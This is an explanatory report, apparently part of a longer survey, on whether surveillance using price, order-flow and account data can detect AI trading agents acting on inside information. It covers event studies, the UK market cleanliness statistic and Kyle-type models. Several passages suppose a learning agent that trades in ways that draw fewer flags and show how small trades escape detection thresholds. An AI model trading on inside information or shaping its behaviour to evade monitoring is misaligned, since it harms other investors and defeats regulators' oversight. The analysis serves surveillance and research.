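# Detecting insider trading by autonomous trading agents from market data

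## Insider trading, market data and trading agents: the basics

Insider trading means buying or selling shares or other securities using important information that is not yet public. In a typical case, a lawyer working on a takeover learns that the bidder will pay well above the market price, buys shares in the target company, and sells them after the announcement has pushed the price up. Most countries with a stock market forbid this. Regulators, exchanges and brokers look for it in records of prices, orders and accounts, using statistical methods that economists began to develop in the late 1960s.

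Those methods were developed when the suspects were people. In 2026, several American brokers began letting customers have AI agents trade for them. An agent that can read its owner's email could find a takeover plan there as easily as it finds a news headline.

### What the law forbids

Inside information, which US lawyers call material non-public information, is information that is not public and would probably move a price if it were. Under US law, illegal insider trading depends on a breach of duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes it in its guide *Insider Trading* as trading on such information in breach of a relationship of trust, such as an employee's with the company. EU and UK law broadly bars anyone who holds inside information from trading on it, however they got it. The EU rule, Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation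 (EU) No 596/2014*), covers even a stranger who "knows or ought to know" that the information is inside information. The UK kept nearly the same wording in its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

The US and European approaches can treat the same trades very differently. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer that prepared takeover documents. He used what he learned there to buy shares in the target companies and sold them at a profit after the bids became public. In 1980, the US Supreme Court found no fraud because he owed the targets' shareholders no duty, as Langenbucher (2026) recounts in *Insider Trading in Crypto Assets*. Today's European rule would prohibit the same trades. The SEC has since closed this gap in US law with Rule 14e-3. According to the law firm Willkie, the rule bars anyone from trading on inside information about a tender offer (a public offer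 to buy out a company's shareholders), whether or not they owe a duty.

*Insider Dealing by Outsiders in the US and EU* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2024) describes another difference. In the US, a financial analyst or whistleblower may typically trade on confidential information as long as they break no duty to its source. In the EU, they have a defense if their insight came from analyzing public material, but even that defense is legally uncertain.

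Two accounts can place the same order in the same minute, one lawfully and the other not, and the market data will look identical. An observer can infer at most informed trading from such data, which is trading on knowledge that the price does not yet reflect, whether or not the trader obtained it lawfully.

### The order book and the people in it

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people are offering to trade. Suppose that for one stock the highest offer to buy (the bid) is $9.98 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $10.02, with 300 shares available at that price and another 700 at $10.05. The gap of four cents is the bid-ask spread. A trader who wants 500 shares at once pays $10.02 for the first 300 and $10.05 for the other 200, which raises the lowest ask to $10.05. An insider who buys a lot in a hurry therefore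 pays more per share and moves the price in a way that shows up in market data.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. They profit from liquidity traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, such as a pension fund investing new contributions or a family selling shares to buy a house. They lose money to informed traders. Suppose the stock above is worth $10.00 on public information, and an insider knows that a takeover bid at $13.00 is coming tomorrow. A market maker who sells the insider a share at $10.02 loses $2.98. The market maker earns about two cents on each share traded with everybody else, so it takes about 149 of those shares to recover the loss.

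Market makers usually can't tell which customers are informed, so they protect themselves by widening the spread and by raising their prices after a run of buying. Since the 1980s, economists have used these responses to estimate how much informed trading is going on.

Trading even a few hours before news comes out can be very profitable. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows this incidentally. It tested a simple rule on 2026 US stock prices, which was to buy a stock for one day after a headline reported that the company beat its earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and to bet against the stock after a miss or a cut. When the headlines carried only a calendar date, the simulation traded at the afternoon close on news that came out later that evening. Trades on those after-hours headlines earned 1.03% each, but lost 0.08% each when Wang replayed the headlines at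 their true publication times, so all of the profit came from trading before the news was out.

### Three layers of market data

The lawyer's purchase leaves traces in three sets of records, and far fewer people can see the last of them than the first.

The public record consists of prices and volumes, which anyone can download. An analyst can use it to check whether the target's price or trading volume rose more than is normal for that stock before the announcement. A clear rise doesn't prove insider trading, since press speculation or good guesswork can also cause one, and it doesn't identify a buyer. A small purchase in a heavily traded stock isn't noticeable in this data.

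Order flow is the stream of orders, cancellations and trades behind those prices, time-stamped to fractions of a second. Exchanges sell much of it with the names removed. Analysts can use it to work out whether buyers or sellers started the trades, how large the imbalance between buying and selling was, and how far the price moved for each share bought. From these they can estimate how much informed trading took place in a given stock over a given period, but not who did it.

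Account-level records link each order to a customer. Only brokers, exchanges and regulators see them, and a broker sees only its own clients. Investigators can use these records to check whether an account had bought the stock before, how the purchase compares with its usual trade size, whether the owner sold straight after the news, and whether the same few accounts repeatedly make well-timed trades. A lawyer's purchase of 2,000 shares may stand out in these records even if it is undetectable in the first two layers.

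"Market behavior alone" means all three layers together, without messages, interviews or an agent's internal logs. Brokers whose customers use AI agents face nearly the same restriction. Robinhood, a large American retail broker, classes the outside agents its customers connect as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood can see the orders such an agent places, but any record of the reasoning behind them is held by the customer or the AI company.

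### From an alert to a case

Surveillance begins with an alert, a signal from a rule or statistical model that a person should review some trading. Alerts for insider trading usually come after the announcement, because before then hardly anyone without the inside information knows which trades to look at. An analyst at the broker or exchange then checks for an innocent explanation, such as a newspaper rumor or a customer who buys that stock every month. The analyst closes many alerts at this stage and passes the rest to the regulator as referrals.

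If the regulator opens an investigation, it can demand phone records and messages, question people, and list who knew about the deal and when. It brings a civil or criminal case only if this evidence connects the trader to the information. EU law makes the case easier to prove by presuming that a person who traded while holding inside information used it, though the accused can rebut this. The regulator must still prove that the person held the information, and it is unsettled what it would mean for software to hold or know something.

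Investigators have limited time, so the quality of alerts matters. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and the false-alert rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. To work out how likely an alert is to be right, an analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of real cases among everything the detector examines.

The share of a detector's alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the fraction of accounts that belong to insiders. In a hypothetical example, a million accounts trade ahead of a set of announcements, and 100 of them belong to insiders. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alert rate of 1% would flag 80 insiders and 9,999 innocent accounts, so about one alert in 126 would be correct. If 10,000 of the accounts belonged to insiders, the same detector would flag 8,000 insiders and 9,900 innocent accounts, and nearly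 half its alerts would be correct.

Recall is also hard to measure because nobody has a list of all insider trades, only of those that came to light. A detector that does well on that list may only be good at finding careless insiders.

### Trading agents and who uses them

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on and places orders without a person approving each one. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) gives the example of a program that sells if the share price drops below 50 euros. The paper calls such programs "automated" and keeps "autonomous" for systems that learn. According to figures it cites from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, algorithms accounted for around 80% of trading in shares and bonds in 2018 and 2019. That total probably includes a lot of trading by software that only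 chooses the timing and size of orders after a person has picked the stock. A fixed-rule program will act on inside information only if somebody feeds it in, in which case a human insider is using the program as a tool.

Other agents learn their strategies through reinforcement learning, without anyone writing them down. The program acts, receives a score such as its profit, and adjusts itself to score higher next time, over very many rounds. If being flagged lowers the score, for example because a broker freezes the account, the program may learn to trade in ways that draw fewer flags, even if its designers never asked for that.

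It is unclear how much real trading such agents do. Poelzig and Dittrich see a clear trend towards self-learning systems, based on regulators' reports from 2018 to 2023 and the growing share of AI in patent applications for algorithmic trading. Patents are weak evidence of use, and the earliest of the reports, by the German regulator BaFin, found that AI-based algorithms did not yet dominate how institutional investors carried out their trades.

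The newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Wang describes a program that puts prices, indicators and news into a prompt, uses the model's answer to decide what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker. These agents spread quickly among retail investors in 2026. Finder lists launches by the broker Public on March 31, Robinhood on May 27, the crypto exchange Coinbase on June 11, and SoFi in late June. On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about these products, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

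At the end of September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, for customers with no technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood (2026) itself said only that eligible US customers would get the agents "soon". The company also said that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Looking up a price presumably counts as a use, so the number of trades must be far smaller.

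The agent trades from a dedicated account, so the broker, at least, knows which orders came from software. By default, the new app requires the customer to approve each trade, though customers can switch this off at any time. While approval is on, the agent only proposes trades and is not autonomous in the sense used here, so a count of the app's agents will overstate the number of autonomous ones.

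Professional trading desks are more doubtful. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that institutional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because an agent might go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but a week later Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, described a similar picture from a survey of firms. Nearly half had generative AI in production, with little autonomy so far, and "in production" can include many uses unrelated to placing orders. So for now, language-model agents that trade on their own are mostly in small customers' accounts.

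These agents do not seem to be good stock pickers. Wang tested six models on three periods of US market history, in 91 runs overall. No run produced a statistically significant return beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The agents' individual picks did about as well as random stocks from the same sector. The models were small to mid-size and made decisions only once every five trading days, so stronger or faster agents might do better. The agents did follow instructions well. Adding one rule about holding cash in uncertain markets cut the share of one model's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points. Wang advises people who build such agents to supply any advantage over the market themselves.

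Inside information can give a trading agent an edge, and the agent's owner could supply it on purpose or by accident. Would the measures that regulators and exchanges already use detect an agent trading on it? Could an agent that learns from experience find ways to trade on it that those measures miss?

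## Price and volume before announcements: event studies from 1969 to today's official statistics

The oldest of these measures uses only public prices. In 1969 Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll published a study of 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange. A split gives shareholders more shares, each worth proportionately less, so it appears to add nothing to the company's value. For each stock, the economists estimated how its monthly return usually moved with the market's. They subtracted that expected return from the actual one in the months around the split, averaged the differences across stocks, and added up the averages month by month. The total climbed for more than two years before the split and then went flat. Companies tended to split their shares after doing well, and by the time of the split the price already reflected the good news.

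Fama and colleagues' technique, which economists now call an event study, works for any news with a date, although they weren't using it to look for insiders. Takeovers were an obvious subject because the target's price nearly always jumps. In *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity* (1981), Arthur Keown and John Pinkerton followed American takeover targets day by day and found that about half of the total price rise came before the first public announcement. They attributed this early rise to widespread trading on inside information. Gregg Jarrell and Annette Poulsen replied in 1989 that press rumors explained the size of these early rises better than any other factor they tested. Regulators and lawyers still have much the same argument about the UK's official figures.

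### The method, step by step

An analyst first chooses two periods. The estimation window shows how the stock normally behaves, so it has to end before any leak is likely. The event window is the period under suspicion. *Measuring market cleanliness* (Dubow and Monteiro, 2006) used an estimation window of 240 trading days ending ten days before the announcement, and an event window of the last two trading days before the announcement.

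Next comes the return to expect on each day of the event window. Under the mean model, this is simply the stock's average daily return over the estimation window. The market model also allows for what the rest of the market did:

expected return = α + β × market return

β measures how strongly the stock usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily drift on top of that. The analyst estimates both by regression over the estimation window. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window.

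Suppose α is 0.02% and β is 1.2. Two days before a takeover announcement, the market rises 1% and the stock rises 3%. The expected return is 1.22%, so the abnormal return is 1.78%. The next day, the market falls 0.5% and the stock rises 1.5%. The expected return is now −0.58%, so the abnormal return is 2.08%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is 3.86%.

The last step is to decide whether 3.86% is unusual for this stock. Dubow and Monteiro drew two of the 240 daily abnormal returns at random, added them together, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then compared the real two-day total with these 10,000 totals, which represent the stock's behaviour when nothing special is going on. Later UK versions use a simpler rule. They flag a takeover if the cumulative abnormal return is above the 90th percentile of the stock's own totals in the estimation window.

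### What one insider adds to the price

If a stock has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns) of 2% and its returns are independent from day to day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%. If returns also follow a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, at about 3.6%. The stock's return will exceed that in one two-day period out of ten, even without insider trading.

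If an insider's buying lifts the price by 0.3%, ordinary price movements need to add only 3.3% to trigger a flag, which happens about 12% of the time instead of 10%. Out of 100 takeovers with such an insider, the test would flag about 12, ten of which it would have flagged anyway. The insider would have to push the price up by the full 3.6% for an even chance of a flag, and by about 6% for an 80% chance. An AI agent with a few thousand dollars in a retail account will rarely move the price of a listed company by even 0.3%.

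An analyst would need to pool about 900 takeovers to tell a 12% flag rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). The UK had about 65 usable takeovers a year from 2020 to 2023, and at that rate collecting 900 would take nearly 14 years.

Widening the event window doesn't solve the problem either, because it adds noise. Over ten days, the same stock's threshold would be about 8.1%. But a short window misses anyone who bought before it began, and Dubow and Monteiro conceded that theirs would "both begin too late and end too soon" to catch every case.

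They also accepted that much insider trading never shows up in prices, but argued that the measure would still track changes over time if the share that does show up stayed constant. This assumption is weak if insiders adapt, and weaker for software that learns to trade with less effect on the price.

### The UK's market cleanliness statistic

Dubow and Monteiro worked for the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator that the FCA later replaced. They examined whether a law that made insider trading easier to punish from December 2001 had reduced it. They picked out announcements with an abnormal price move over four days, which were the two days before the news, the day of the news and the day after. They then counted how many of these had an abnormal move in the right direction in the first two days. For takeovers, the share rose from 29.3% (29 of 99) in 2000 to 38.6% (22 of 57)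 in 2004.

Part of this came from how Dubow and Monteiro chose the announcements. A chance price jump just before the news made an announcement more likely both to enter the sample and to count as suspicious. When they replaced the real pre-announcement returns with random ones, they still got an average of 8.6 suspicious cases for 2000 and 6.4 for 2004. The corrected figures were 21% for 2000 and 28.9% for 2004. Neither the original nor the corrected figures showed any sign that the new law had worked, though the first fines under it came only in 2004 and were as low as £1,000.

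The FSA revised the method a year later, which drastically changed the results for large companies. For trading updates and similar announcements by FTSE 350 companies, the 2006 method had given 34.5% for 1998–2000 and 37% for 2002–03, or 22.8% and 21.7% after correction. The Global Treasurer's *FSA Confirms Improvement in 'Cleanliness' of UK Financial Markets* (2007) reported revised figures of 19.6% and 11.1% for those periods, followed by 2% for 2004–05. The revised method showed the rate nearly halving between the first two periods, where the original had shown no real change. The FSA later dropped the large-company figure because of doubts about the input data, but kept the takeover figure.

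The market cleanliness statistic for takeovers, which the regulator has reported since 2008, is the share of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal price rise. It stayed close to 30% from 2007 to 2009 and then fell by half. Five FCA economists investigated the decline in *Why has the FCA's market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased since 2009?* (Goldman, Hunt, Minter and colleagues, 2014). Abnormal price rises preceded 44 of 144 takeover announcements in 2009 (30.6%) and only 8 of 53 in 2013 (15.1%).

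The economists pointed out that even a market with no leaks would score 10% on average, because the threshold is the 90th percentile. Such a market would produce eight or more flags out of 53 in about one year in six. The 2013 figure is therefore much closer to zero insider trading than it looks.

They also reran the test with stricter thresholds. The numbers expected by chance in this table follow from the thresholds and the sample sizes.

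| Threshold | Flagged, 2007–09 | Expected by chance | Flagged, 2010–13 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 145 of 492 | 49 | 63 of 341 | 34 |
| 95th percentile | 101 of 449 | 22 | 40 of 316 | 16 |
| 99th percentile | 44 of 449 | 4 | 14 of 316 | 3 |

The fall appears at every threshold, and it remains with a different model of expected returns, event windows of up to ten days, and controls for the kind of company being bought. With those controls, the odds of a flag were 47% lower in 2010–13 than in 2007–09.

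Goldman and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was a decline in informed trading. The drop began in the last quarter of 2009, a few months after the FSA won its first criminal conviction for insider trading, and more convictions followed every year. The researchers did not claim that the prosecutions caused it, because a single drop in one country isn't enough to separate the effect of enforcement from everything else that changed after the financial crisis. They also raised the possibility, important for trading agents, that insiders kept trading but in smaller amounts or in ways that moved the price less, which would lower the statistic too.

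The share of UK takeovers preceded by suspicious trading later rose again. Reuters' *Suspicious trades precede 19 percent of UK takeovers* (2017) gives the figure for 2016, and City AM's *Annual fall in suspect share dealing occurring before takeovers, FCA report finds* reports 22% for 2017 and roughly 10% for 2018. The FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* reports 18%, 22%, 8% and 25% for 2019 to 2022. Chance alone could explain these swings. With 65 takeovers a year and a constant true rate of 17%, the figure would fall between about 8% and 26% in most years, and all seven figures are in that range.

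### The November 2024 revision

The FCA's market cleanliness figure for 2021 was 7.7%, which is less than chance alone should produce. *Market cleanliness statistics 2021/22* suggests that the Covid-19 turmoil of March 2020 was partly responsible, because it fell in the estimation windows of some 2021 takeovers and made later price rises look ordinary.

A change in volatility after the estimation window can greatly alter the chance of a false flag. If the example stock's volatility were 4% during the estimation window and then fell to 2%, the threshold would be 7.2% instead of 3.6%, and the chance of a false flag would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. If volatility instead rose from 2% to 4% after the window, the chance would be about 26%.

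Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*, set out to fix this and two other faults. The old statistic used closing prices up to the day before the announcement, so it ignored trading on the day itself, although 35% of takeover announcements in 2023 came during market hours. It also left out companies that had received another bid within the past year, which removed almost 8% of takeovers in 2023.

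The new version uses prices at five-minute intervals. Its event window is the 48 hours up to five minutes before the announcement, and its estimation window is 60 days instead of 240. It then compares the target with 500 randomly chosen stocks from the FTSE All-Share index:

1. For the target and each of the 500 other stocks, the FCA calculates the cumulative abnormal return over the same 48 hours.
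2. It ranks each result against that stock's own 48-hour returns in the estimation window. A stock at the 95th percentile has done better than in 95% of those earlier periods.
3. It ranks these percentiles against each other, and flags the takeover if the target comes in the top tenth.

In a market-wide rally, many stocks do well compared with their own records, so the new test flags a takeover target only if it does even better. In a slump, a modest rise can be enough. When Rahimi and colleagues tried the test on daily prices for 2020, it flagged a takeover where the target's rise was only at the 66th percentile of its own record, because the other stocks were doing so badly compared with theirs.

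Rahimi and colleagues call the takeovers that only the new test flags "false negatives" of the old test, and those that only the old test flags "false positives". These labels assume the new test is right. The researchers did not check either test against takeovers where someone is known to have traded illegally, so the comparison shows how often the tests disagree but not which one finds more insiders.

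The revision raised the statistic for 2022 from 25% to 35.3%. For 2021, the FCA's five-year averages imply a new figure of about 24%, three times the old one. Much of the increase came from using five-minute prices. When Rahimi and colleagues ran the old test on these prices, it flagged 35 more takeovers over four years, 26 of them announced during market hours. They stress that the higher figures are not evidence that the market became less clean.

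### The 2025 figures, and how many flags are chance

The FCA's market cleanliness statistic rose from 37.8% in 2024 (*Market cleanliness statistics 2024/25*) to 41.1% in 2025, when the five-year average was 33.74% (*Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*).

The five-minute prices and the 500 comparison stocks haven't reduced the test's false positive rate. A flag still requires only a place in the top tenth. This is a one-sided test at the 10% level, so a clean market would again score about 10%. In a year with 65 takeovers, that means six or seven flags, and anything from two to eleven would be consistent with chance.

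If the test catches every real early price rise, 41 flags per 100 takeovers means that roughly 35 of the 100 had one and the other 65 or so added six or seven flags by chance. The true split may differ somewhat, because over 65% of the targets are small companies worth less than £200 million, and many of their shares trade rarely. The FCA could measure the chance rate directly by running the test on the same companies at random dates when no bid was coming.

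The rise from 37.8% to 41.1% could easily be chance, because with only 65 to 100 takeovers in a year, chance can move a figure near 40% by ten to twelve percentage points either way. But the gap between 41.1% and 10% is far too large to be chance.

Australia's regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), chose a much stricter test for its *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2016). The test flags an announcement only if a price move that large would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, so it should produce one false flag per 100 clean announcements instead of ten. It also misses more insider trading. In the worked example, the threshold would rise from 3.6% to 6.6%, and the insider who moves the price by 0.3% would raise the chance of a flag from 1% to 1.3%. ASIC tests all kinds of price-sensitive announcements, not just takeovers, so its percentages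 can't be compared with the UK's.

Since 2018 the FCA has also published an abnormal trading volume measure, based on unusual increases in trading before price-sensitive announcements of every kind. It covers shares and some derivatives. An insider's buying adds to volume even if it doesn't move the price, so in principle this measure could catch trades that the price-based one misses. In 2025 it flagged 154 of 1,898 announcements (8.1%), up from 89 of 1,585 (5.6%) in 2024.

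The announcements aren't fully independent, because one turbulent week can raise volume in hundreds of stocks at once. If they were, a rise of that size across so many announcements would be unlikely to come from chance. The FCA's annual page gives no significance level for the volume test, and without one the 8.1% is hard to interpret. At a 5% level, chance would account for about 95 of the 154 flags, and at a 10% level it would produce about 190, more than the FCA found.

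### Leaks, lucky guesses and volatility

If the price really does rise early in about a third of UK takeovers, many of the buyers may have read about the bid in a newspaper, and buying on a press report is usually legal. Between April 2024 and May 2025, the media reported on 42 of 110 UK deals (38%) before any official statement, according to figures that the *Financial Times* obtained through a freedom of information request and City AM cited in *FCA 'concerned' over number of takeovers leaked to press*. A consultancy put the share at 31% across 509 deals worldwide.

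Leaks on this scale could account for the whole statistic. If the price had jumped within 48 hours of the announcement in all of the 38% of deals that leaked, and a tenth of the rest had been flagged by chance, the total would be 44%, which is more than the FCA found. The real contribution must be smaller, since some stories appear weeks ahead and others don't move the price. Matching press reports to flagged takeovers deal by deal would narrow the estimate, but neither the FCA's page nor City AM's article includes this comparison.

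The FCA sometimes describes this as the media "correctly predicting" takeovers, but in its *Primary Market Bulletin 54* (2025) it complained that people involved in deals were deliberately giving details to the press, such as the news that a board had rejected a first offer and that a higher one was likely. City AM reports that one suspected motive is to fend off rival bidders. Passing on inside information like this is an offense even if nobody involved buys a share. A flag caused by a leak may therefore still point to a breach of the law, but by the person who leaked the information rather than the person who traded. The FCA seems to be acting on that distinction. Boguslawski (2026), in *As suspicious M&A share trading rises, UK watchdog stresses need to be proactive*, reported in August that the FCA was prioritizing how confidential information is handled during a takeover, and not relying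 only on prosecuting traders.

It isn't clear that leaks have become more common. Simon Wood, a takeover lawyer quoted in LexisNexis' *Market Standards Trend Report*, says that a similar share of bids began with a leak about ten years earlier and that regulators have simply started paying more attention. In Australia, however, ASIC linked a temporary worsening in 2023 to a busier deal market and more media reports ahead of announcements, according to FINSIA's *ASIC reveals integrity challenges in equity markets*.

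Mondaq explains that under UK takeover rules, a company that has received an approach must announce a possible offer if rumors start or its share price moves in an untoward way. When a price rise forces the announcement, the rise necessarily comes just before it. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* found that press speculation or price moves had forced 40% of the announcements that opened UK bids in 2024. Some of those moves may have been chance. If a company in secret talks has a random price jump and must go public the next day, the test will probably flag it. The UK figure could therefore exceed 10% even without insider trading or leaks.

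Goldman and colleagues warn against comparing countries for the same reason. Where a company can wait for a formal offer before disclosing anything, insiders have longer to spread out their purchases, and much of the price rise may happen before the two-day window opens. They cite an earlier study of the Mexican stock exchange in which company announcements had no effect on prices, apparently because the news had leaked long before. Because prices did not move on the announcements, that market would have looked very clean by the market cleanliness statistic.

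There is much less evidence for good guesswork by analysts. Some investors buy likely targets, and Goldman and colleagues found that flags were more common for companies whose shares had done badly over the past year, which bidders may look for. But an analyst who works out from public accounts that a company is cheap has no particular reason to buy in the last two days before a bid. When the economists moved the two-day window earlier, they found fewer suspicious price moves. That timing fits leaked news better than patient analysis, although the forced announcements would produce the same pattern.

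The FCA also cites volatility as a cause. Alliance News' *FCA says suspicious share trading occurs before 41% of takeovers* (2026) quotes it as saying that global economic and political conditions had probably increased the number of signals in both prices and volumes. This is plausible for volumes but less convincing for prices, because the FCA revised the statistic in 2024 to remove the effect of market-wide volatility. Volatility confined to particular companies or industries could still affect the statistic, since the comparison stocks come from the whole market.

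Market manipulation can also cause an early price rise that looks much like the kind an insider would cause. Mondaq describes a 2026 FCA warning about fraudsters who pose as bidders for very small companies. They leak the supposed approach or press the company to disclose it, then sell once the price has risen.

### From a flagged takeover to a trader

The statistic shows that prices in the UK market rise shortly before takeover announcements far more often than chance would explain. It can also reveal a large and lasting change, such as the fall after 2009, if the method and the disclosure rules stay the same. It can't show how much of the early movement comes from insider trading. To estimate that, researchers have to start from prosecuted cases and allow for the ones nobody caught.

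Prices also cannot be used to identify a trader, because a price combines everyone's orders into one number. Suppose a target's shares rise 5% in two days after extra buying of 100,000 shares. One insider may have bought them all, or 200 newspaper readers may have bought 500 each. The price record could be identical in both cases, and it would not change if the buyer were a program. An insider who buys options instead of shares may be even harder to detect. Dubow and Monteiro argued that this hardly matters, because arbitrage (trading that keeps related prices in line) transmits the effect to the share price, but Rahimi and colleagues count the absence of derivatives as a limitation.

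In individual cases, event studies are more useful for deciding where to look. Dubow and Monteiro note that the London Stock Exchange used abnormal returns to generate alerts, which it referred to the FSA, and that the SEC may present such evidence in court when trying to prove securities fraud. For the market as a whole, the FCA and ASIC now publish measures based on individual accounts alongside the price-based ones. ASIC (2024) explains that it does this because ordinary volatility can make price moves look abnormal when nobody has traded suspiciously.

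## Order-flow measures of informed trading, from 1985

An event study needs an announcement to work back from, but two papers in 1985 gave economists a way to look for informed trading on any day by examining orders. Someone who knows that a stock is worth more than its price will buy rather than sell, so informed traders push the balance of orders one way. The papers modeled how far market makers would move prices and widen spreads in response, so an analyst could estimate informed trading from real prices and spreads.

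### Kyle's model: how an insider's orders move the price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of trader. One insider knows exactly what the stock will be worth. Liquidity traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the sum of all orders, so if the insider buys 5,000 shares and a pension fund sells 3,000, they see net buying of 2,000. They supply those shares at a single price, which competition forces them to set at their best estimate of the stock's value, so they break even on average.

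In the simplest version, everyone trades once. The stock's price before trading is p₀, and only the insider knows its true value, v. Everyone else knows only that v follows a bell curve around p₀ with a standard deviation of s dollars. The liquidity traders' net order follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of u shares. The insider chooses how many shares to buy, x, without knowing that net order.

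1. Suppose that market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. The insider expects to pay p₀ + λx per share, because the liquidity traders' orders average zero. The expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx) × x.
2. This profit is highest at x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. Beyond that point, each extra share costs the insider more, by raising the price of all the others, than it earns.
3. Market makers know that the insider will behave this way. They therefore expect net buying to equal b × (v − p₀) plus the liquidity traders' random order, where b = 1/2λ. Their best estimate of v rises with each share of net buying by the covariance of v and net buying, divided by the variance of net buying. This gives λ = bs² / (b²s² + u²).
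4. Substituting b = 1/2λ and solving gives λ = s/2u and b = u/s.

So the insider trades u/s shares for every dollar of mispricing, and each share of net buying raises the price by s/(2u) dollars. Economists call s/(2u) Kyle's lambda.

Suppose that s is $2 and u is 100,000 shares. Then λ is $0.00001 per share, so the price rises by $1 for every 100,000 shares of net buying. An insider who knows that the stock is worth $4 more than its price buys 200,000 shares. This raises the price by $2 on average, leaving an expected profit of $2 a share, or $400,000. Buying 100,000 shares would earn $3 a share on average, and buying 300,000 would earn $1 a share, so either would give an expected profit of only $300,000.

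Even in this example, where the insider has no fear of getting caught, the price moves only halfway to the true value on average. Half the information stays hidden, since seeing the new price reduces the variance of the stock's value by only half, which lowers the standard deviation from $2 to about $1.41.

Market makers break even, so the insider's profit comes from the liquidity traders, who also provide what Kyle calls "camouflage". If the liquidity traders traded twice as much, the insider would buy twice as many shares and make twice the profit, without the price becoming any more informative.

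An insider's buying stands out in a stock's total order flow only if it is large relative to the liquidity traders' net orders. With u at 100,000 shares, as before, liquidity traders alone produce net buying of more than 164,500 shares on 5% of days. A rule that flagged every such day would catch an insider who buys 200,000 shares 64% of the time, but one who buys 2,000 shares only 5.2% of the time, barely above the 5% rate for days with no insider. An AI agent in a small retail account would usually buy even less. More recent versions of the model, such as the one in *Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025), add legal penalties, which give the insider a further reason to trade less.

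Insiders can also spread their orders over time. In Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, the insider trades a little in each round, and the information enters the price gradually. When trading is continuous, the insider's expected profit is twice that of a single round, and the price reaches the true value only at the end.

Kyle's equations imply that with continuous trading, total order flow has the same statistical pattern as the liquidity traders' orders alone, so monitoring it by itself would not reveal an insider. Large imbalances are no more common than in a market without one. The price response does differ, because market makers who know that an insider is present move the price with every order. The insider's trades also tend to go in the same direction from one moment to the next, unlike the liquidity traders', but only someone with account records could see that.

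To estimate λ from real data, an analyst splits the day into short intervals, subtracts seller-initiated from buyer-initiated volume in each, and regresses the price changes on the difference. If the price tends to rise by one cent for every 1,000 shares of net buying, λ is $0.00001, as in the example. But since λ equals s/2u, it can be high either because someone has valuable private information or because few liquidity traders are active, as in a holiday week.

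The estimate also depends on what market makers believe. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2017), in *Chasing Private Information*, point out that these measures assume everyone knows informed traders are present. If a lawyer buys shares knowing of a takeover plan that nobody else suspects, market makers have no reason to respond more strongly than usual.

### Glosten and Milgrom: why there is a spread

Kyle's model has a single price and no bid-ask spread. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) explained the spread with a model in which customers arrive one at a time. Each can buy one unit of stock at the ask, sell one at the bid, or leave. The market maker has no costs, and competition keeps the expected profit on each trade at zero. A spread still appears, because a customer's decision to buy is evidence that the stock is worth more. The ask must equal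 the stock's expected value given that the next customer buys, and the bid must equal its expected value given that the next customer sells.

In a simple example, a stock will turn out to be worth either $11 or $9, with equal probability. One customer in ten knows which, and the other nine, called liquidity traders, buy or sell at random. If the stock is worth $11, all the informed customers and half of the rest buy, which is 55% of the total. If it is worth $9, only 45% buy. A purchase therefore raises the probability of $11 from 50% to 55%, and the expected value from $10.00 to $10.10. A market maker who expects to break even sets the ask at $10.10 and, by the same reasoning, the bid at $9.90. Out of every 50 purchases, about five come from informed customers, who cost the market maker 90 cents each, and 45 come from liquidity traders, who bring in an average of 10 cents each, so a $4.50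 loss is offset by a $4.50 gain.

After one purchase, the market maker moves the bid to $10.00 and the ask to about $10.20. A long run of purchases would move both close to $11. If three in ten customers were informed instead of one in ten, the opening spread would be 60 cents instead of 20, and some liquidity traders might not trade. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market can shut down altogether if insiders are too numerous or too well informed. It then stays shut until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way.

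Every customer in this model trades the same amount. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets*, let customers choose how much to trade. Informed traders prefer to trade more at any given price, so market makers offer worse prices on large orders.

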